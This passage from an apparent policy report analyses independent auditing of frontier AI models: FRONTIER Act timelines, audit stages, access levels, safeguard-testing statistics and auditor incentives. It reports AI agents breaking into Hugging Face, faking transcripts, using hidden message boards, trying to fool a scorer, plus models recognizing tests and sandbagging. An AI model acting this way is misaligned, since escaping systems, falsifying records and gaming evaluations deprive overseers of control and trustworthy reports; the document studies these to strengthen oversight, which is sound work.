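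That arrangement moves the difficulty to the licensing stage. Before granting a license, the Under Secretary must find that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses achieve acceptable mitigation. Under a strict reading, no official could honestly make that finding today. The duty to hire an IVO begins only after the Under Secretary has licensed one, so this reading could delay the adequacy assessment indefinitely. Congress could instead require a plan that is reasonably likely to find serious weaknesses.

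Assessors can meet that lower requirement with current methods. Finding the three weaknesses at Dunmore did not require estimating the chance of an epidemic. Biologists got past the filters in two hours, 40 people had access they did not need, and nobody was watching the hacking tests. An assessor can therefore show that safeguards are inadequate long before anyone can show that they are adequate. An IVO's report is more reliable when it lists faults than when it lists none.

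### When benefits excuse the risk

Very dangerous models can pass a benefit-and-risk test if they are useful enough. Suppose more people used D4 for office work and its benefits rose from $4 billion to $20 billion a year, while its filters stayed as weak as before. The expected harm would still be $10 billion a year, so D4 would now meet the standard despite a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a million deaths.

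*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, a statement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also objects that developers, which have a strong incentive to release, would be the first to decide whether a high-risk model's benefits justify deploying it. The IVO would make its own assessment with access to the company's records, but the bill doesn't require the developer to wait for its conclusion before release.

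There is a reasonable case for counting a model's benefits. If any chance of catastrophe were unacceptable, no frontier model could pass, even one that helps researchers design vaccines. American chemical law long balanced benefits against risks to decide whether a substance posed an "unreasonable risk". Legal Planet's *The Unreasonable Risk of TSCA Reform* (2015) describes this as an advantage, since most people accept more risk from substances that serve important purposes.

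But under the chemical test, regulators weighed the likelihood and severity of harm against the benefits society would lose from a proposed restriction, and considered whether substitutes were available. Under that approach, if better filters cost $50 million a year and cut expected harm by $9.5 billion, Dunmore would have to install them no matter how useful D4 was. If a safer rival could do most of D4's work, D4's benefits would also count for much less. In 2016 Congress went further and told regulators to ignore costs when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable, and to weigh them only when choosing a restriction.

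An absolute ceiling, such as a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of catastrophe, would avoid trading lives against convenience, but assessors cannot yet make the estimate it requires. A rule based on the next safeguard needs less precision, because an assessor only has to judge whether the risk a particular fix removes is worth much more than the fix costs. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's comparison as a minimum and also require developers to adopt any such fix. Dunmore would then have to replace its filters whether D4's benefits were worth $4 billion or $20 billion.

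## Timing the audit

Even a good standard helps only if auditors apply it in time. Outside biologists got past the filters on Dunmore's D4 in two hours, but if they had tested it a year after launch, criminals would have had that year to do the same. An external audit can take place before a training run, during it, before the company's own staff use the model, before release, at fixed intervals, or after an incident. Earlier audits can prevent more kinds of harm, but auditors have less to examine.

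### Before and during a training run

Before a training run starts, an auditor can't test the model but can review the plan, which shows how many operations the run will use, what data it will train on, who will have access to the weights and which monitors will be running. The auditor can also study the previous model's test results, since the new model will probably be at least as capable. At this stage, a company can easily leave papers on enhancing viruses out of the training data, whereas removing that knowledge later might mean training again. It can also secure its servers before they hold anything worth stealing.

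Delay at this stage leaves chips idle. If each of 20,000 chips costs $2 an hour, a 30-day wait costs about $29 million. A company could avoid most of this cost by submitting its plan a month before the chips are free.

During a run, engineers regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the partly trained weights. Outsiders can test a checkpoint while the run continues, so testing mainly takes up their own time. Because a model's ability rises gradually as compute multiplies, it makes sense to test at each doubling. D4's run of 3 × 10^26 operations would need tests at 3.75 × 10^25, 7.5 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^26, and again at the end. In a 90-day run at constant speed, those points fall on about days 11, 23, 45 and 90.

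A partly trained model may fail a test only because it has not yet learned to follow instructions, so testers have to fine-tune a copy first or they will underestimate the model's abilities. Reinforcement learning can improve one skill quickly, so tests need to be more frequent at that stage. If a checkpoint shows a dangerous ability, the company can stop training before it has a finished model that it cannot protect or control.

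The White House accord also covers training. On December 3, its signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to aim for a board committee to meet by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Neither date depends on when any company trains a model.

### Before internal use and before release

Once a model is ready for staff to use, testers can measure nearly everything except how the public will use it. A check then can stop a model from damaging the company's own systems or breaking out of them, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The check also slows research, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments. Neither the Illinois law nor the FRONTIER Act requires an outside check before internal use begins. Under the federal bill, developers would send officials their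 own risk summaries every three months, so staff could use a new model for almost three months before officials read about it.

An audit just before release gives the best evidence about misuse, because testers can attack the model together with the filters the public will face. Each day of delay loses the company sales and some of its lead over rivals. For an open-weight model, this is the last check that can prevent harm, whereas a company can still withdraw a closed model after release. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), the company suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after launch, and restored it on July 1.

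### At fixed intervals and after an incident

A yearly audit shows how a company behaves over many months, which is useful for matters that change slowly, such as who has access to the model weights. It doesn't delay releases, but the auditor finds most problems after they have exposed people to risk.

After an incident, the auditor can see which safeguard failed. The inquiry takes staff time, and the company may need to keep some systems offline, but it can prevent a repeat. It also depends on someone noticing the incident. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours for reporting a critical safety incident begin only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so the reporting period would never begin for an undetected breach.

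### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 focuses on the weeks before a model's release. An early draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, while companies wanted 14, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. The final figure was 30 days.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under the framework, developers can ask whether a model still under development counts as a "covered frontier model". They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when selected organizations get the model, which may be well before the public does. If Dunmore gave banks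 and hospitals a month of early access to D4, the government could have the model for two months before the public launch.

The test for coverage is classified and measures only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would apparently not be covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the threshold and applies it, with no outside validation.

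The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorize a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limits agencies acting under the order, but Congress could still require approval by statute.

Officials finished the framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News, but had not published it by October 13. On that date, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and who has access to it. No report of its release seems to have appeared by early December. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what the reviewers tested,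 or whether 30 days was long enough. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that smaller developers also have trouble preparing for a review, since mainly big companies have read the framework.

In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). In August, an NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

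Several governments may also want to test a model before release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic in September not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them. If two governments each need 30 days, testing one after the other takes 60 days, rather than the 30 it would take if they tested at the same time. Britain's institute may also lose its chance to test before release if the company doesn't wait for it.

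### The FRONTIER Act's calendar

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives combines regular reports with others that particular events would trigger.

| Report or check | When | Who prepares it |
|---|---|---|
| Report on a new or substantially modified model | By the time of release | Frontier developer |
| Critical safety incident report | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours to law enforcement if lives are in imminent danger | Frontier developer |
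| Summary of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the Under Secretary agrees to another schedule | Large frontier developer |
| Compliance audit | Every year | Independent third party |
| Adequacy assessment | At least every six months; the IVO may choose to report more often | IVO |
| Supplemental report | Within seven days of a changed judgment | IVO |
| Ad hoc assessment | Whenever the Under Secretary requires one | IVO |

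An IVO would have to submit a supplemental report within seven days of deciding that its earlier favorable finding no longer held, that its recommended fixes would no longer be enough, or that the developer's account of its fixes was no longer accurate. The bill does not limit how long the IVO may take to decide. The Under Secretary could order an ad hoc assessment to reproduce a finding, check on fixes or respond to a significant change in risk, for instance after an incident.

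Halden Systems, which owes only the compliance audit, would have no scheduled outside check between one yearly audit and the next.

The adequacy assessment would also start late. Suppose Congress enacts the bill on July 1, 2027. The Under Secretary has 180 days, until late December, to write licensing rules, but no deadline for granting the first license. If the Under Secretary grants it on July 1, 2028, Dunmore has another year to hire an IVO, and the first assessment report could arrive as late as the end of 2029, two and a half years after enactment. Dunmore would need a compliance auditor by July 2028, although the bill sets no deadline for finishing the first audit.

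The extra year allows time for IVO capacity to grow, because the duty takes effect once a single IVO has room for one client, and several very large developers would need an IVO. But the Under Secretary may order ad hoc assessments "at any time", which appears to include that year. Congress could shorten the wait to 90 days once there are enough licensed IVOs to serve every company in the top tier.

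### One company's launches in 2026

Anthropic's release notes show how these intervals compare with the industry's pace. They list 11 model launches between February and October: Opus 4.6 (February 5), Sonnet 4.6 (February 17), Opus 4.7 (April 16), Opus 4.8 (May 28), Fable 5 (June 9), Sonnet 5 (June 30), Opus 5 (July 24), Fable 5.1 (September 1), Opus 5.5 (September 22), Sonnet 5.5 (September 28) and Haiku 5.5 (October 7). Fable 5.2 followed around November 9, bringing the total to 12. This count excludes Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes as the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, and the April preview of Mythos, which went only to selected partners.

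Assume that outsiders could have tested each model from 30 days before its launch, and that each scheduled check took place on one day.

| Schedule | Models tested before launch | Models missed |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, on January 1 | 0 | 12 |
| Yearly, on the best possible date (such as September 15) | 3 | 9 |
| Six-monthly, on January 1 and July 1 | 1 (Opus 5) | 11 |
| Six-monthly, on the best possible dates (such as March 20 and September 20) | 4 | 8 |
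| Before every release | 12 | 0 |

Some of these models, perhaps including the small Haiku 5.5, may fall below 10^26 operations, so a law might not cover all 12. The table also slightly understates the oversight under the six-monthly schedule, because an IVO would work at the company between reports and might see a model early. But the bill would not require it to examine each model before launch. At Anthropic's pace, a company would launch about 30 models in the two and a half years before its first adequacy report.

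If every release had received a 30-day review, reviewers would have worked on about four days out of every five between January 1 and November 9, and on three models at once for part of September. A team that stayed at the company would suit this schedule better than separate appointments for each review. Longer reviews would fit badly, since Opus 4.8 replaced Opus 4.7 after 42 days, less than half of the 90 days in the order's first draft. Congress could have the IVO publish a short opinion on each new frontier model by its launch date, without making the launch wait for a favorable opinion.

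### Approval before training

Taken literally, a "training run audit" would require someone outside the company to approve a run before it starts. The argument for this is that some harms begin before there is a finished model to release, since thieves can copy a checkpoint and agents can escape from a training exercise. Among audits at different stages, only approval before training could keep a dangerous model from existing.

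Officials approving a training run in advance would have to judge a model that does not yet exist, and they could not tell from the size of the run whether the model would be able to troubleshoot virus experiments. They would either approve nearly every plan, making the check a formality, or refuse some on a guess. They would also have to decide what counts as a new run, since a company can keep improving one model through stages of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

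The FRONTIER Act contains only a weak version of the idea. A large frontier developer could not develop a frontier model without filing its entry for the public register, but the entry contains no safety information. The penalty for not filing would be $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over a 90-day run, which is less than the 20,000 chips in the earlier example cost per day. A company would also have 90 days to file after it first qualified, long enough to finish its first frontier run. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a run only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

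A narrower approval would avoid much of the guesswork. Before a large run, an assessor would confirm that the weights are secure, that monitors cover the training exercises, and that the company has named the checkpoint scores at which it will pause. The assessor can check all of this before the model exists because these are facts about the company. Danger would be judged later, at the checkpoints. To keep a slow assessor from blocking research, the run could begin if no answer came within, say, 14 days. According to MeriTalk, the American AI Security Act, which would require a government review before release, would similarly let a developer proceed if officials miss their deadline.

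## Carrying out the audit and reading its results

An auditor can learn little about a frontier developer without its help, so an audit begins with an agreement about what she may ask and see. She then reads documents, interviews staff, tests the model and its safeguards, samples the logs, and sends the company a draft for comment before she signs a report. METR published an unusually detailed account of this kind of work after studying the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, covering both the findings and the gaps in the evidence.

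### Agreeing the scope

An audit's scope sets the questions, the period, the models and the terms of publication. On July 29, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions or worked together, and whether the hacking exercises encouraged the behavior. OpenAI requested the question about the exercises and chose the period, June 26 to July 13.

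Under these terms, METR could not investigate the agents' use of unauthorized message boards in training since May, or their compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13. It also could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern or how training had produced the behavior. METR did not check OpenAI's own account of the incident. OpenAI brought in outside advisers to do that, including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

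METR planned to send three investigators for two days, so they could not have answered every question. A narrow scope is a bigger problem when a company uses it to leave out the thing that failed. The FRONTIER Act would prevent some of this. The yearly auditor would check the whole framework, which must apply to each of the developer's frontier models, and the IVO would have to consider internal use. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge. Dunmore's agreement could allow this with one sentence letting the auditor follow up anything she finds that bears on a promise in the framework.

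### What each kind of access can support

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors cannot support strong conclusions if they can only send a model prompts and read its answers. They wanted auditors to work with the weights and see the training methods, data and the company's own test results. Until then, audits of the strongest models had relied mainly on queries.

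| Access | Claims it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | The public product gave these answers to these prompts on these dates | What the model can do behind its filters, and whether the company has since changed the product |
| The model without safeguards | The model can do at least this much, and the safeguards normally block it | Whether more training would bring out further abilities |
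| Reasoning records and logs of actions | What the model did, and the reasons it wrote down | Reasons it did not write down, and missing or faked entries |
| Weights | What a thief could make the model do by fine-tuning it, and whether its internal signals fit its stated reasons | How the company uses and guards the model |
| Training records | How much compute the run used, what data went in, and what behavior the training rewarded | Whether the finished model learned what the records suggest |
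| Staff and internal files | Who decided what, what they knew, and whether the rules work in practice | Anything that staff do not know or choose to hide |

A company can grant any of these kinds of access without the others. To test the model without its safeguards, auditors need the company to turn off the filters, which sit outside the model, and to provide a version that does not refuse requests, since refusals come from training. Auditors do not need to take the weights away, because they can send their experiments to run on the company's computers.

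Auditors have since obtained much more than query access. In 2025, Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports (METR, 2025). At OpenAI, METR read raw reasoning from about 1,300 agent transcripts. In autumn 2026, it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic provided benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of progress and interviews for that work, according to a statement by its co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

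The largest gap in access at OpenAI was that METR could not query the unreleased research model that ran about 95 percent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. The investigators could read what it had done, but they could not test whether it would still have attacked if given a solvable exercise.

After a misconfiguration let Claude models reach the open internet during security tests, Anthropic signed a newer, broader agreement with METR to investigate. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and both sides can extend it.

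### Documents and interviews

Documents show what a company decided and what it knew at the time, so a memo that staff wrote before anyone planned an audit is better evidence than one they wrote for the auditor. Neither proves that anyone followed the decision. Even if Dunmore's files contained a sound rule for approving access to D4's weights, the auditor would still need the access logs to see whether managers applied it.

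METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) shows what a document review can achieve. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to a catastrophe through its own actions. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and a draft of an internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions. METR graded each major claim on whether the evidence was clear, the reasoning was sound, and METR agreed.

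METR agreed with the overall conclusion but found significant problems in the reasoning behind several claims. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also objected that the main evidence for limits on the model's ability to work alone was a small survey of employees. Anthropic privately gave METR more detail about a scan of the training exercises, which reduced one concern from significant to minor. METR also learned from Anthropic's private answers that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, which made METR slightly more suspicious of the other experiments.

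Access to internal files also lets an auditor compare what a company publishes with what it knows. METR saw the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but says those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research.

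Interviews help an auditor understand records and learn what they omit. METR spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained, among other things, how the company had put together the data. Interviews are much worse for measurement. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that its newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because the answers took little effort and one person working faster does not speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

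At Dunmore, the auditor would learn more by asking an engineer to show her the last warning he sent and the reply he got than by asking whether the company takes warnings seriously.

### Testing the model and its safeguards

D4 scored 62 percent, which shows that it can troubleshoot virus experiments at least that well under the conditions of the test. A low score would be harder to interpret, because the testers might have given poor instructions or left out useful tools, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. Before testers report that a model lacks an ability, they have to try hard to bring it out, if necessary by fine-tuning a copy. One of METR's criticisms of the Opus 4.6 report was that it did not use fine-tuning or reinforcement learning in this way when assessing whether the model could conceal its reasoning.

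Testers of safeguards need to know how often the safeguards fail. Suppose Dunmore replaces the filters that biologists beat in two hours. Testers make 300 independent attempts to get help with a virus past the new filters, and the filters block all of them. The true failure rate could still be well above zero. If each attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that all 300 fail is:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰

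When *p* is 1 percent, the chance that the filter blocks all 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. A worse filter would be less likely to block them all. If the filter does block them all, the failure rate is, at 95 percent confidence, at most about 1 percent. At a rate of 1 percent, a million similar uses would produce 10,000 failures.

Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate of this limit, and the estimate works well for 30 trials or more.

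| Independent trials, no failures | Highest plausible failure rate (95 percent confidence) | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1 percent | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 percent | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001 percent | 1 |

The 95 percent means that an auditor who always calculates the limit this way will set it too low at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that Dunmore's filters meet the limit.

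If one of the 300 attempts had succeeded, the limit would rise to about 1.6 percent. Dunmore might fix that weakness and ask the auditor to report a clean result, but she would need 300 new attempts on the repaired filters to bring the limit back to 1 percent.

The calculation also depends on the trials being independent. If the testers ran each of 30 prompts ten times, and the filters always treat the same prompt the same way, the test has only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5 percent.

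Attackers, unlike randomly chosen users, also keep trying and learn from what fails. Even if an attacker learned nothing and each attempt had a 1 percent chance of working, 300 independent attempts would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success. The time skilled people need to beat the filters is therefore often more useful than a failure rate, and the auditor should report both.

No audit will include three million expert attacks. Companies usually answer that they have several layers of protection, so a filter that fails on 1 percent of attacks and a monitor that misses 10 percent of those failures would together let through 0.1 percent of attacks. Multiplying the rates this way is valid only if the layers fail independently. A trick that disguises a request about viruses as a cooking question might fool both, so testers have to attack the layers together.

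### Models that recognize tests

A clean result means much less if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Researchers call recognizing a test "evaluation awareness." Suppose the auditor gives D4 the chance to copy its own weights in 300 trials, and it never does. If D4 recognized 80 percent of the trials as tests and always behaves well when it knows it is being tested, only about 60 trials are evidence of its ordinary behavior. The upper limit on its failure rate in situations it believes are real then rises from 1 percent to 5 percent. If it recognized every trial, the result would put no limit on that rate.

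METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was about evaluation awareness. Anthropic had relied on artificial scenarios and on honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave when it seems safe to do so. METR thought this evidence was weaker without an in-depth analysis of whether the model could tell it was being tested. METR had also seen mild misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more.

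METR added that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. An auditor working before release would not have that evidence.

Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to fool a scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. They might not have broken into anything during an ordinary coding job, so bad behavior in a test does not directly measure behavior in use either.

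Auditors can partly address the risk that a model recognizes when it is being tested. They can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being under test, and report results separately for trials with and without such remarks. A model can recognize a test without writing it down, though, so the trials without remarks may still include some it recognized. Auditors can also build tests from real work, for example by replaying a logged task up to the point where the model could misbehave. With access to the weights, they can look for internal signals that accompany recognition, weaken them, and see whether the model's behavior changes. They can also examine logs of the model's real use.

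### Sampling the logs

An auditor can't read everything, so she samples, and she can easily miss rare problems. Suppose Dunmore has 2,000 records of staff opening D4's weights, and ten of them are improper. If the auditor checks 100 records at random, she has about a 60 percent chance of missing all ten. She would have to check about 520 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. She can do better by checking every record from nights and weekends and sampling the rest, as long as she describes the method.

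The company may also choose which records the auditor can sample. At OpenAI, METR first received about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, METR drew 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the set covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity.

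OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. METR drew another 100 messages and matched 99 of them to an agent in the larger set. At 95 percent confidence, this means that agents outside the set wrote at most about 5 percent of the messages, which fits METR's estimate that agents in the set wrote well over 95 percent. METR had slightly over 90 percent of the activity, because many transcripts had gaps.

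Without that check, METR might have published conclusions based on less than a third of the activity. An auditor can run the same check at Dunmore by comparing the security team's list of people with access against the storage system's log.

Records can also be false, like the transcripts that agents faked at OpenAI. METR could not rule out subtler fakes than the ones it found. It checked its reconstructed timeline by asking OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions, and the times agreed closely.

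Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The six days of work used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. The AI agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious.

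About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that its analysts had misled it. In October 2026, NIST and two American security agencies published voluntary practices that address this weakness. According to the National Law Review, they recommend that people verify the key facts and that models from a different family than the original model cross-check them. They also recommend that developers keep tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs and preserve weights and checkpoints after an incident. An auditor could ask for all of these in advance.

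### Keeping secrets during the audit

Developers have good reason to control what auditors take away, because an auditor's notes could help a rival train a better model or help a criminal get past the filters. METR's investigators therefore worked on OpenAI's premises and wrote part of their first draft there, and OpenAI sent the draft to the investigators' own accounts the next morning. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others and marked where it had done so.

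Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest using AI tools to summarize material that a company cannot share directly. The auditor would then need a way to test the summaries, for instance by choosing a few at random and reading the originals on site.

The FRONTIER Act would give both kinds of auditor timely access to the records, staff and systems they reasonably need. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer could make the yearly compliance auditor work on the premises and limit her note-taking, copying and removal of materials, but restrictions on an IVO would have to be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect business secrets. In its report, the IVO would have to describe any material limit on its scope, access or information.

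The bill does not specifically require the compliance auditor to report what she could not see. Congress could fix this by extending the IVO's rule to her.

Limits on notes also make it harder for anyone to check the auditor's work later. An IVO must keep the materials that support its report for at least five years, but the bill does not require the compliance auditor to keep anything. The auditor's working papers could stay in a sealed archive at the company, where a second auditor or an official could read them if someone disputed the findings.

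Secrecy affects readers most when a company removes the evidence for a conclusion. For its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR assessed Anthropic's redactions on four points:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much;
- whether the stated reasons were right;
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether the missing material mattered to any of METR's disagreements.

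There were only five redactions, and METR thought that publishing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk. One passage that Anthropic had labeled as intellectual property was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property.

In METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by contrast, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was driving the speedup would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgment. A second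 expert with the same access could read the hidden evidence and publish only whether it supports the conclusions.

### The draft, the reply and the signed report

A company should see the findings before the public does, because auditors make factual mistakes. METR sent OpenAI six versions of its report between August 1 and August 21, and OpenAI responded with four rounds of comments or redactions. METR published the report on August 26, four weeks after agreeing on the scope. The exchange improved the evidence, because OpenAI offered the larger set of transcripts after METR described the gaps in the smaller one in its draft. But METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and readers cannot tell how much those changes softened it.

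An auditor can limit this influence by accepting factual corrections only with evidence and recording every change. METR did something similar with the Opus 4.6 report. It reviewed two versions, from February and March 2026, and published a separate review of each with an explanation of the differences. METR (2026) recommended that readers use the earlier review, which covered the report as METR first received it.

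The FRONTIER Act would require an IVO to send its report to the developer and the government at the same time. The bill does not give the company a chance to correct a draft, though the IVO could check facts with staff as it worked. If Dunmore received a report on June 1, it would have until June 15 to tell the IVO how it had responded or planned to respond to the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to sign its opinion on that response. By July 1, Dunmore would have to send the Under Secretary its own report with that opinion, and publish a summary and a redacted copy of the IVO's report. Because the IVO may be judging plans rather than finished work, a favorable opinion in June would not show that Dunmore had fixed anything.

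Officials could ask the Under Secretary to review an overbroad redaction in an IVO's report, but the bill has no such procedure for the compliance audit report. Its clauses on that report also conflict. One gives the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of any report that a developer redacts, and another gives officials access only to a redacted version. For both reports, the developer would publish the summary that most people will read.

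Brundage and colleagues want reports to follow a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Dunmore's auditor might write that her finding on the virus filters applies only to D4 with the current version of the filters. If Dunmore updated either a week later, the finding would lapse.

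### Signs of a poor audit

METR's investigation at OpenAI had several serious weaknesses, which readers know about because METR described them. A poor report tends to leave such things out, so a reader should look for these signs:

- The scope excludes the safeguard or the period that caused concern, and the report does not explain why.
- The company chose the records, and the auditor did not check how complete they were against another source.
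- The report says that the model "passed" without giving the number of trials, the number of failures or the highest plausible failure rate.
- Testers tried only the public product with its filters on, but the report draws conclusions about what the model can do.
- The report does not discuss whether the model recognized the tests.
- AI tools did much of the analysis, and nobody checked it by hand or with a model from another family.
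- The report does not say what the auditor could not see, or whether the company's redactions removed evidence that mattered.
- Every finding agrees with the company's own account, and there is no record of what changed between the draft and the final version.
- The conclusions have no date or conditions, so the company can go on quoting them after it has changed the model.

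## Choosing auditors and keeping them independent

A company that wants an easy audit can often get one by choosing its auditor. Developers already choose and pay many of their outside evaluators, and the FRONTIER Act would keep that arrangement. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat in the California Assembly who worked on the state's auditor laws, points to the conflict of interest this can create.

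### What a lenient auditor stands to gain

Suppose Dunmore pays Marsh Lane, a fictional audit firm, $5 million a year. Over the next five years, Marsh Lane's license is worth $60 million, with $25 million coming from Dunmore and $35 million from other clients. Marsh Lane's auditor finds that 71 people can open D4's weights, although Dunmore's framework allows only 50. If Marsh Lane reports this, Dunmore will hire another firm and Marsh Lane will keep only the $35 million. If it omits the finding, it will keep the whole $60 million unless someone catches it, in which case it will lose its license and all the income the license would have brought in.

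If *p* is the chance of being caught, leaving the finding out pays when:

(1 − *p*) × $60 million > $35 million

This is true whenever *p* is below 25/60, or about 42 percent.

The break-even chance of being caught equals Dunmore's share of Marsh Lane's business. For a firm with a hundred equal clients, any chance above 1 percent would make honesty the more profitable choice. AI auditors cannot spread their business so widely because there are so few developers. If five very large developers paid equal fees, a firm that audited all of them would still get 20 percent of its income from each, and a firm that audited only two would get 50 percent.

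Officials can remove the $25 million gain by assigning auditors themselves, because Marsh Lane would then no longer lose the contract by reporting honestly. Dunmore could still offer a reward on the side, such as a consulting contract. Paying auditors a fixed fee from a pool that all covered developers fund would stop Dunmore from using the fee to reward or punish Marsh Lane, but officials would have to set the fee high enough to cover the work.

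| Arrangement | Leniency pays if the chance of being caught is below |
|---|---|
| Dunmore hires and pays Marsh Lane, and an honest report always ends the contract | 42 percent |
| Dunmore hires and pays Marsh Lane, and an honest report ends the contract 40 percent of the time | 17 percent |
| Dunmore is Marsh Lane's only client, and an honest report always ends the contract | 100 percent |
| Officials assign Marsh Lane at a fixed fee from a pool | Leniency never pays |
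| Officials assign Marsh Lane at a fixed fee, but Dunmore offers it a $3 million consulting contract for a clean report | 5 percent |

Repeating some audits raises the chance of catching a lenient audit firm. Suppose a second team repeats one audit in five, chosen at random, and always finds what the first team left out. Over five years, the chance of catching a firm that is lenient every year is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent, well above the break-even point of 42 percent. If the second team notices the omission only half the time, the chance drops to 41 percent, just below break-even.

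### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence that such measures work comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly environmental audit by a firm they hire and pay. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions.

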